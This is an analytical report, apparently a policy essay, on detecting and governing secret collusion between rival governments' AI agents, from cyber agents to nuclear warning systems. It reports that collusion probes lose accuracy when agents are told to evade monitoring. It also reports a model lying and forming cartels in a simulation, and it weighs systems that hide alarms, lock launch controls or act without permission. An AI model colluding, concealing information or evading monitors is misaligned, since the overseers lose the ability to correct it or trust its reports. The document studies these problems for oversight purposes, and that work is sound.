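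Even a perfect log records only what happened, but tacit cooperation depends partly on what the agent would have done if the rival had attacked. Eschenbaum and Meylahn therefore suggest querying a frozen copy of a pricing program about every possible situation. They map which prices the two sellers would choose next after each pair of prices. When sellers compete, most situations lead straight to the low price. When they punish undercutting and then forgive it, many situations pass through a bottleneck, the price war, before returning to the high price. In tests with Q-learning sellers, the size of this bottleneck had a correlation of 0.67 with the profit gain.

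A cyber agent would be much harder to map. Two agents with ten possible moves each and a memory of five rounds have ten billion possible histories. The map also requires both agents' strategies, so the government would have to guess the rival's. And the map can miss sellers that retaliate permanently, because their price war looks like ordinary competition. The truce in the original port calculation depended on the same kind of retaliation.

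### Reading the model's internal activity

Rose and colleagues' probes of models' internal activity gave almost perfect results for agents that had orders to collude. But Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that such probes mostly detect the order itself. Their 2,500 simulated committee meetings and 1,476 simulated code reviews included agents that received the order but refused to follow it.

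A probe trained by the published method could not separate colluders from refusers. Its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. A probe trained with refusers among its examples scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the order from the text the model was processing.

They then gave agents the order but let them choose whether to join, and trained a probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. The probe scored 0.73 with the order removed, which suggests the decision itself leaves some trace. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, it caught 45 percent of attempts to collude, and training it on more examples did not help.

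Mohsin and Rahman also tried their probe on recordings of agents that had begun colluding on their own, where its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. A simple program that counted words scored 0.89, because those agents discussed their plans openly. The probe could still be useful against prompt injection, where a rival plants an order that the government cannot see.

Hidden goals that come from training are harder to detect reliably. The researchers trained collusion into a model's weights, so no order to collude appeared anywhere. The probe for orders flagged every run with that model, but also 21 to 28 percent of the clean runs. The probe for decisions raised no false alarms but caught only 14 percent of that model's runs. In a separate test, a probe caught 87 percent of attempts to collude. That share fell to 71 percent when the agents were warned that someone was monitoring them,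 and to 55 percent when colluders were also told to evade detection.

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, translated a model's internal activity into words the model was inclined to produce. Words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared in this readout for 86 of 100 colluding agents just before they replied, and for 33 of 100 agents in the same positions with honest instructions. A cyber agent has to deceive intruders as part of its job, so it might cause false alarms even more often.

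They also built a detector that looks for ideas shared by two agents but not by others in the group. It had an average AUROC of 0.92 without any labelled examples of collusion, but its AUROC fell to 0.52 when agents had different roles. Both agents also have to run on the same model, and the detector requires access to both, which neither government in the port has.

### How many alarms would be real?

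If collusion is rare, most alarms from these tests would be false, as with the detector for hidden messages. Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 is collusive, and a detector catches 90 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of innocent encounters. Out of 100,000 encounters, 100 are collusive, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 innocent ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8 percent, are real.

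A second test with the same accuracy can then check every alarm. If its errors are independent of the first test's, the results improve quickly:

| Tests that an encounter must fail | Real cases caught (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Two | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| Three | 73 | 12 | 85% |

Each further test multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by 0.90/0.05, or 18, but it also misses some real cases. After three tests, the government has missed 27 of the 100.

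The second test helps much less if it repeats the first test's mistakes. If it wrongly confirmed half of the first test's false alarms, perhaps because both rely on the same log, about 2,500 false alarms would remain, and only 3 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. Tests that use different kinds of evidence are more likely to make different mistakes. For example, an outcome screen would flag a cautious agent for not attacking, but a partner-swap test should clear it if it is just as cautious with a newcomer. The government could run the outcome screen, which takes less work, on every encounter and use the swap test only on those it flags.

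The detectors researchers have tested would do little better alone. Mohsin and Rahman's probe for decisions caught 45 percent of attempts, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. If 1 in 1,000 encounters were collusive, about 4 percent of its alarms would be real, compared with about 0.3 percent of alarms based on Molinari and Bettineschi's word readout.

Nobody knows how often rival states' agents would collude, and the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on that rate. If 1 encounter in 10 were collusive, two thirds of the first detector's alarms would be real, even without a second test.

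## Could rival governments monitor for it together?

If the two governments in the port compared records, they could test whether each agent's behaviour depended on the other's. A government working alone can rerun its own agent to learn how that agent responds to the rival's moves, but the government mostly has to guess why the rival's agent acted as it did.

### What the second record adds

Suppose one government reviews 200 days of activity. Its agent attacked on 100 of those days, and the rival's agent attacked on the following day 58 times. After the 100 quiet days, the rival's agent attacked only 22 times. It seems to be punishing attacks and rewarding restraint, as it would in a tacit truce. But the rival's records might reveal that its government had secretly ordered raids during half of the period:

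| | Rival attacked after an attack | Rival attacked after a quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 58 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
| Raid orders in force | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| No raid orders | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |

When the rival's agent had orders to raid, it attacked 70 percent of the time, whatever the first government's agent had just done. It attacked only 10 percent of the time otherwise, because it was following orders. The first government's agent fought more during the raids because it was responding to them. Only one agent was adjusting to the other, so they were not coordinating.

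The first government could investigate this alone by making its agent attack on randomly chosen days, because the timing would then not depend on the rival's secret orders. But these would be real attacks, and even a clear response would not prove that the rival's agent was acting without permission. Its government might have told it to answer every attack and otherwise stay quiet. The first government could find out by seeing the instructions the rival gave its agent.

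Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) say in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* that the fundamental difficulty in monitoring AI agents is telling coordination from correlated behaviour. They suggest that developers who adapt the same open-weight model could be required to disclose how they retrained it and what instructions they gave it. In the port, both governments would learn from these disclosures whether their agents were related.

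### Why a government might refuse

A rival that read a cyber agent's log would learn which tools the agent uses, which servers it has reached and which weaknesses it has found. The agent's instructions could also reveal planned operations. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, discuss this kind of exposure and three other risks of joint work: it could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

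Each government may also suspect the other of editing its records. Comparing the two logs can expose some edits, because an attack by one agent usually leaves traces in the other side's network, and deleting it from one log would create a mismatch. But each government's orders and its agent's reasoning trace appear only in its own records, so the other side can't check them this way. In the 200-day example, the rival's government could have invented the raid orders afterwards to hide that its agent was retaliating.

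A government could make its records harder to alter undetected by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's entries, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them later. The government could still write false entries on the day itself.

A government that is gaining from a truce between the agents sometimes won't want its rival to know about it. If the rival's agent has stopped attacking while the government's own agent keeps copying files, sharing records could prompt the rival to retrain its agent. The government that thinks it is losing from the truce has the most reason to propose sharing records, so the other government might infer from a proposal that it is the one gaining.

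### When sharing is stable

Suppose each government values seeing the rival's log at 4, partly as evidence of collusion and partly as intelligence, and expects showing its own to do 3 in damage. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the first government's score and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| First government shares | 1, 1 | −3, 4 |
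| First government withholds | 4, −3 | 0, 0 |

The governments face a prisoner's dilemma too, so the truce calculation also applies to them. If they exchange logs repeatedly and stop for good after a refusal, sharing is stable when the discount factor d is at least (4 − 1)/(4 − 0), or 0.75. In general, the threshold is the damage from showing a log divided by the value of reading one. If the damage is as large as the value, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

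Faked logs make this much harder. If a government could supply harmless fakes for ten exchanges before the rival noticed, d would have to be about 0.97.

A neutral body could change the governments' incentives by collecting their logs, keeping them private, and releasing its finding only if both governments take part. Suppose the finding is worth 2 points to each government and the risk of a leak lowers a government's score by 0.5. Each government then scores 1.5 if both share, and a government that withholds its log scores 0, so sharing is stable even in a single round. Mutual refusal is also stable, because a government that shares alone risks a leak and learns nothing.

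This arrangement fails if both governments like the truce. Suppose each values the truce at 2 and expects a finding to end it. Taking part is then worth −0.5, so both refuse. They would have less reason to refuse if they expected to approve the truce after learning about it.

A government that hands over an accurate log also has to convince its rival that the log is accurate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the similar problem of how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about promises by states rather than restraint by AI agents, but some of its reasoning applies here. Private assurances are "cheap talk" because a dishonest government can give them as easily as an honest one. Spending money on a joint monitoring centre would prove little more, since a government that planned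 to cheat might pay for one too.

A government has a direct reason to keep its promise if it puts down a deposit that it loses only by breaking that promise. In the direct exchange of logs, a government gains 3 by cheating once. If it has a 25 percent chance of being caught, the deposit has to be worth more than 12 to deter it. Both sides would also need to trust whoever holds the deposit.

Patell and Guest add that a state's intentions can change with its leaders or as it becomes more powerful. This is a strong argument for sharing as little detail as possible, because a government cannot take back a log it has shared if a hostile leader later comes to power in the rival state.

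### From hotlines to joint simulation

Incident notification is the least intrusive form of joint monitoring, and the only one that the United States and China have begun to set up. They announced a communication channel for AI incidents after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which closely match except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries as well. *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that economic officials had discussed early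 warnings of AI threats before the summit.

Neither statement, as quoted, defines an AI incident. Bucknall and colleagues recommend agreeing on a common definition, and on what information to share with whom. They consider shared protocols like this, and research into verifying claims about AI, less risky for rivals than joint infrastructure or evaluations. But a hotline helps only if someone notices something worth reporting, and the truce in the port looks like an ordinary lull in attacks to either government. A useful definition would have to include an agent's unexplained restraint as well as its attacks.

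Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would seek during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
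- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact is still a proposal. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Under the proposal, developers would report to governments and the public. This would help if a company noticed strange behaviour in a model that a military also used, but the proposal does not mention rival governments comparing their own agents' records.

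Agreed tests would require somewhat more trust. Each government could run the same partner-swap test on its own agent, using counterparts both sides had chosen, and report the result without handing over logs. But it could test one version of the agent and deploy another. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo training that made it refuse certain requests. They add that a rival would also have to rule out systems it doesn't know about. Bucknall and colleagues suggest working together on audits whose results others can verify.

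The Open Skies Treaty is a useful precedent. It lets countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Governments could limit the detail in their logs in the same way. The comparison in the 200-day example needs only three yes-or-no entries a day: whether each agent attacked and whether raid orders were in force. These entries would reveal no tools, and the governments could delay releasing the orders until the raids were over.

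Rivals can also share a safety technology and each use it separately. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues note that these devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. A government might share the design of a tool that detects hidden deals in the same way, but if the design leaked, the government's own agent could more easily be adapted to evade it.

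A neutral body could compare more detailed records under seal, including orders and reasoning traces. It would need staff whom both governments trusted, and it would be an obvious target for spies. If the two sides built the checking software together, one side could hide a flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the software in the open and paying people to find flaws. This would protect the software, but the body would still depend on each government to supply complete records.

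Joint simulation would provide the strongest evidence. Investigators could put both agents in a copy of the port, make one of them attack, hide that agent's moves or replace it, and measure how the other responded. This would also be the most dangerous kind of joint monitoring for the governments, since each could learn how to defeat the other's agent. Joint testing may require access to the models and the systems they run on, and either could be compromised. The American and British AI safety institutes have tested an OpenAI model together, but the two countries are allies.

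The agents could also learn to cooperate in the simulation, as Q-learning sellers did when they trained together. Investigators would therefore have to delete anything the agents had learned about each other before returning them to the real port.

### Borrowing from cartel enforcement

Governments have long experience breaking up secret cooperation between companies. Idowu and colleagues adapt many of the methods governments use to AI agents, often assuming that a platform or overseer has authority over all the agents. Rival states have no such authority over them, and this affects some methods much more than others.

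| Method | Use among humans | Version for AI agents | What rival states could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Lower an agent's score or remove its tools | Each could punish its own agent |
| Leniency | The truck maker MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Spare the first agent to report collusion | They would have to pass on confessions |
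| Audits | Regulators look for suspicious patterns in bids | Replay random encounters with communication removed | Each could audit its own agent, but a two-sided audit needs an agreement |
| Rotation | Agencies move staff before they get too close to an industry | Change models, partners or overseers | Each could rotate its own agent and overseers |
| Separation | Independent monitors attend bid meetings | Keep the team that trains an agent from setting the alarm threshold | Each could do this alone |

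Rotation and separation are the easiest to adopt because they need no common authority. Under separation, a unit that benefits from quiet daily reports would not decide whether they are suspicious. As in the trenches, rotation could fail if those leaving briefed their replacements.

Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which Chica and colleagues nearly eliminated collusion between Q-learning programs by penalising those that charged more than the market average. But a government that penalised its agent for holding back might train it to attack when caution was wiser. It also could not enforce a ban on the rival's agent. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could make a tiny change to a punished model and release it as a new one. A rival state could do this without outsiders being able to check.

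Leniency depends most on a common authority. A company in a cartel confesses partly because it fears that another member will confess first and expose it to the same regulator. In the port, each agent answers to a different government. Suppose an agent's score falls by 10 if its government learns of a secret truce from someone else, and by 2 if the agent confesses. The agent estimates a 30 percent chance that the other agent will confess. If the governments always pass confessions on, the expected penalty for silence is 3, so confessing is better unless the truce is worth more than 1 to the agent. If they pass on only one in ten, the expected penalty for silence is 0.3, and the agent has little reason to confess. A reliable incident channel could make leniency more effective, even without a common regulator.

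This assumes that the agent can recognize that it is colluding and report it. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent may have learned to collude without any internal representation of collusion, in which case it could not report it. They also warn of false reports, which are a more serious problem between enemies. A government could order its agent to falsely report a truce with the rival's agent, hoping the rival would shut down a loyal defender.

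## Would such coordination be a gain for safety or a failure?

A government that confirmed a secret truce in the port would still have to decide whether to welcome it. The truce might have spared both states a damaging fight, but it would also show that neither state fully controls its own agent. The decision is harder when the systems advise on nuclear weapons, because either too much or too little restraint could be catastrophic.

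### Why it might be a gain

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon built a model of war on this idea in 1995. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains the model and applies it to conflict between humans and AI. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. One has a 60 percent chance of winning it by force, and a war would do 15 worth of damage to each side. The stronger state can expect 60 − 15 = 45 from fighting, and the weaker one 40 − 15 = 25. Any division that gives the stronger state between 45 and 75 leaves both at least as well off as a war would.

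In this model, wars happen when the two sides disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. If the stronger state put its chance of winning at 80 percent and the weaker one put its own at 70, they would demand at least 65 and 55 percent of the territory, which adds up to more than the whole. Two AI systems that privately compared honest estimates could remove the disagreement before fighting began. But a loyal system has the same reason as its government to exaggerate its side's strength. An honest exchange is easiest between systems that care less about winning than their governments do, so this benefit may depend on some disloyalty.

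Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that failed bargaining between advanced AI systems could cause human extinction even if every system did what its developers wanted. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments came close to starting a nuclear war that both would have considered a catastrophe. Greater intelligence might not solve the problem, because two systems can agree that a deal is better than war but disagree about which deal is fair. In the territorial dispute, one system might insist on equal shares and the other on a 60–40 split that reflects military strength. Either split would be better for both states than war, but the systems could still end up fighting if each had learned to reject unfair offers so that others could not exploit it.

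Torges thinks such clashes are more likely between systems trained separately, as rival states' systems usually would be. This is a good reason to build systems that can reach peaceful settlements, but it doesn't justify secrecy, because Torges wants developers to coordinate in advance by making their systems compatible or building one together. A defender of secret truces also has to show that governments would sometimes block a settlement that was good for their people. This is plausible, since commanders in the First World War broke up truces that were keeping their own soldiers alive.

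### Why it might be a failure even if it prevents a war

Two systems that can secretly agree on peace can also make more harmful agreements. To negotiate a truce and keep it hidden, the agents in the port would have to settle on terms, notice cheating and leave the truce out of their reports. They could use the same abilities to protect each other from shutdown or to take power from both governments, as the two systems do through their treaty in *AI 2027*. A government could infer little from a peaceful result about what the systems would agree on next time.

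Secret agreements also take decisions about war and peace away from people who have to answer for them. Commanders could court-martial soldiers for a truce, and senators could question Milley about his calls to China. Voters and officials cannot object to an agreement they don't know about. Restraint isn't always right either, since a state may have good reason to defend an ally or resist an invasion. A system that secretly favored peace in every case would help whichever side was more willing to attack.

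Anderson expects it to be hard to train systems that make peace but never collude, because training against one problem can cause another. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, the model lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the combination of that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of a later model. Although the contest was commercial, a military that trains its agents to be tougher could face similar problems.

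Anyone who calls all secret coordination a failure has to accept some accidental wars that it could have prevented, which is hard to do if the war is nuclear.

### Two warning systems and a false alarm

A more moderate position is that the verdict depends on how the systems acted. To compare it with the other two positions, suppose two nuclear-armed states each use an AI system to read satellite and radar data and advise a commander on whether to launch. A solar storm makes both systems' sensors falsely show incoming missiles. Neither system recommends a launch, and there is no war.

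Four details could change the verdict:

- **One-sided or reciprocal.** Each system may doubt its own data, as Petrov did, or it may hold back because it expects the other to.
- **Within or outside instructions.** The commander may have told the system to weigh the evidence, or to recommend a launch whenever it detects more than a set number of missiles.
- **Disclosed or hidden.** The system may report the alarm and explain its doubts, or show the commander a clear screen.
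- **Reversible or not.** The commander may still be able to order a launch, or the system may have locked the controls.

The table compares the verdicts on six versions of the case. The commander can still launch in all but the last.

| What both systems do | "It is a gain" | "It is a failure" | "It depends on the act" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt their data, as instructed, and say so | Gain | No failure | Gain |
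| Follow a rule for restraint that both governments agreed on | Gain | No failure | Gain |
| Openly refuse to follow a rule that requires a recommendation | Gain | A fault, but people remain in charge | Acceptable |
| Doubt their data, as instructed, but hide the alarm | Gain | Failure | Failure |
| Hold back because the other does, against instructions, and hide the alarm | Gain | Failure | Failure |
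| Openly refuse, then lock the launch controls | Gain | Failure | Failure |

The positions mostly agree when the commander knows about the alarm and can still act. They disagree when the systems got a good result by hiding something or taking away the commander's choice. A hidden alarm is a serious problem even if the systems didn't coordinate, because the commander loses the chance to call the other side or have the sensors repaired.

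Reciprocity affects the verdict less than one might expect, but it matters for whether the restraint lasts. A system that holds back because it doubts weak data should be just as careful the following year, but one that holds back only because its rival does may stop holding back if the other government retrains or replaces that rival. The government it serves would be relying on a foreign system for its safety without knowing it.

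The good outcome that night also doesn't prove that the systems follow a good policy, since they might hold back during a real attack too. Suppose launching on a false alarm does a state 100 units of harm, and waiting through a real attack does it 20 more units than launching at once, because it loses some of its weapons. If q is the chance that the attack is real, waiting is better when 100(1 − q) > 20q, or when q is below 5/6. If waiting would lose the state far more of its forces, so that the added harm was 100 units, it should wait only when q is below 1/2.

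A government can do this calculation itself and tell its system to wait when the evidence is weak, which would give it the restraint it wants without secrecy. Secret restraint adds a benefit only when the government has chosen a worse rule than its system would, or has never considered the question.

### When restraint invites an attack

The chance of a real attack isn't fixed, because an enemy decides whether to attack partly by estimating how the victim would respond. Suppose an attacker gains 10 if the victim does not retaliate and loses 20 if it does. If r is the chance of retaliation, the attack is worth

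10(1 − r) − 20r = 10 − 30r.

Attacking therefore has a positive value when r is below one third. Its value is −17 at r = 0.9 and 4 at r = 0.2.

Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, so restraint that nobody outside the system knows about doesn't weaken it. The danger comes when the rival finds out and the system's own government doesn't. A government might believe it would retaliate 90 percent of the time, while its rival has learned, perhaps from a stolen copy of the model, that the real figure is 20 percent. The rival now has a reason to attack, and the government doesn't know it has a problem to fix. A secret pact between two warning systems to prevent an accidental war carries this risk from the start, because either system could reveal the other's plans to its own government, which might then attack deliberately.

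Governments could avoid this by agreeing openly that both will show restraint, since neither would then know anything about the other's system that the other government didn't. But openness and symmetry aren't enough, because if both governments knew that r was 0.2 on both sides, each would gain 4 by attacking and would want to strike first.

The agreement would have to limit launches based only on a warning and leave both states able to retaliate after an attack. If surviving submarines would retaliate 80 percent of the time, a first strike would be worth 10 − 24 = −14 to the attacker. Both states would be safer from false alarms and still have a strong deterrent. A state whose weapons would not survive a first strike could reasonably refuse such an agreement, even if its rival offered it openly.

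### Open refusal and concealed agreement

When a system openly refuses to recommend a launch, its commander can study the raw data, consult another system, or order the launch anyway. A concealed agreement takes away all these options because the commander doesn't know there is anything to overrule.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes corrigible agents, which let authorised people correct them, change them or shut them down, from submissive agents, which follow any instruction, including malicious ones. A warning system that refuses to endorse a launch but lets its commander replace it is corrigible without being submissive. The review calls it an unsolved problem to design agents that accept legitimate authority but keep ethical limits.

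Leading developers' published rules also favour open refusal. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude may refuse requests as a conscientious objector, even from Anthropic, but should not resist human oversight by lying or sabotage, or collude with other AI systems, including copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour. A 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour, forbids them from pursuing their own survival as a goal or appointing themselves enforcers of law or morality. A hidden pact between warning systems would conflict with both sets of rules, even if it prevented a war.

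These rules describe how developers want their models to act, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that models can act very differently. The rules also may not apply to military systems. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A government that adapts an open-weight model can write its own rules.

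Open refusal can effectively determine the commander's decision if the commander has only a few minutes and no other way to read the data. Governments can reduce this problem by giving commanders a second source of warning that doesn't depend on the same model.

The other weakness is that a government may replace a system that refuses openly with a more obedient one, which might recommend a launch at the next false alarm. A system that hid its restraint would still be there to prevent that war. This is probably the best argument for concealment, but it works only if the system's judgement is better than its government's. A system with terrible judgement could find the argument just as convincing, and its government would have no chance to discover that its judgement was terrible before it did harm.

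### Two correctable systems may not be correctable together

Even if each government's system would accept correction when acting alone, the two systems may not accept it when they interact. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies this problem by extending an earlier single-agent model. In the earlier model, the agent can act, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. Suppose its action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. If the agent waits for a human who always chooses correctly, it gets 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 5. An agent that is unsure of its action's value therefore has a reason to let the human decide.

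That reason becomes weaker if the agent is more confident or thinks the human makes more mistakes. Let μ be the value the agent expects from acting, σ its uncertainty about that value, and β the human's tendency to choose badly. If the agent's beliefs follow a normal distribution, it waits only when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An early version of the paper describes two nations whose cyber-defence systems both detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. In each cell below, the first number is the first system's score and the second is the other's.

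| | Second system acts | Second system waits | Second system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First system waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first scores 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it defers to its government. When both are on, there are two equilibria: both wait, or both act without permission and score half as much. If p is the chance that the other system waits, waiting is worth 2 + 4p and acting is worth 3 + p. A system therefore does better to act without asking its government when p is below one third.

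The researchers offered this case only as an illustration, and the published version replaces it with two advertising campaigns in one firm. Each agent controls one campaign and is optimistic about it but pessimistic about the other. If an agent waits, the manager might approve only the other campaign. In the only equilibrium, both agents launch without approval, and their expected scores are −0.10 and 0.10. If both had waited, their expected scores would have been 0.39 and 0.40.

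Agrawal and colleagues also prove that agents who would wait alone will wait together if the value of their joint action is the sum of the separate values. Small departures from this sum can change the result. With σ and β both set to 1, an agent that expects 0.4 from acting is below the limit of 0.5 and waits. If acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, the agent expects its action to contribute 0.55 when the other agent acts, and it no longer waits. The values of military actions rarely add up this way, since one missile launch can entirely change the effect of another.

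The theorems do not directly cover rival governments, because the main model has one human overseer and agents that cannot communicate. Agrawal and colleagues leave cases with several principals for later work but expect them to be harder. The model also concerns agents that act without permission, whereas the port agents and warning systems hold back without being permitted to.

Both sides of the argument can therefore use this result. Agrawal and colleagues suggest giving agents incentives to coordinate on waiting. If two rival systems each agreed to ask their own government before acting, their coordination would help keep people in charge. But a truce that the agents arranged themselves would leave each government with only partial control. In the port example, either government could retrain its agent to attack, but the other agent would then retaliate, and both would score 1 a day instead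 of 3. A treaty can trap governments in a similar way, but governments choose whether to sign a treaty.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). A briefing on the meeting, archived by The American Presidency Project, confirms that the United States and China had not said this together before.

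Later statements are broader. After the September 2026 summit, China's government affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

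The widest international statement is the UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted in December. It demands human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons and carry orders to them. The United Nations reported that in the earlier committee vote, 118 countries supported the resolution, 44 abstained and 9 voted against it, among them the United States, Russia, Britain and France. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained.

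The United States had agreed to a similar principle with China a year before. The U.S. delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States seems more willing to make a narrow promise to one rival than to accept rules from the UN.

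The wording of these statements matters in the warning-system case, because the systems secretly decided not to recommend a launch.

| Statement | What humans should control or take part in | Does it cover hidden restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Doubtful, because nobody used a weapon |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, if the warning system is part of them |
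| China's account of the September 2026 summit | AI in general | Yes, but without any detail |
| Bessent's account, November 2026 | Military decisions that use AI | Yes, if withholding advice counts as a decision |

A commander whose screen shows no warning still has full authority to launch but doesn't know there is a decision to make. A promise of human control therefore has to cover the information that reaches the commander as well as the final order.

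None of these statements includes a way for a government to show that it is keeping its word. Lonergan notes that the arrangements from the September summit have no enforcement or verification, and treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements need to turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

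There may be some room for such an agreement. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement, but Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that rivals may find it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear systems than on other AI or nuclear issues.

As a safeguard, governments could require warning systems to show commanders every alarm, including any the systems judge to be false, and to explain any decision not to recommend a launch. Two governments could adopt this rule without revealing how much evidence their systems need before recommending a launch. A system could then doubt an alarm openly, as Petrov did, but could not hide it without breaking a clear rule.
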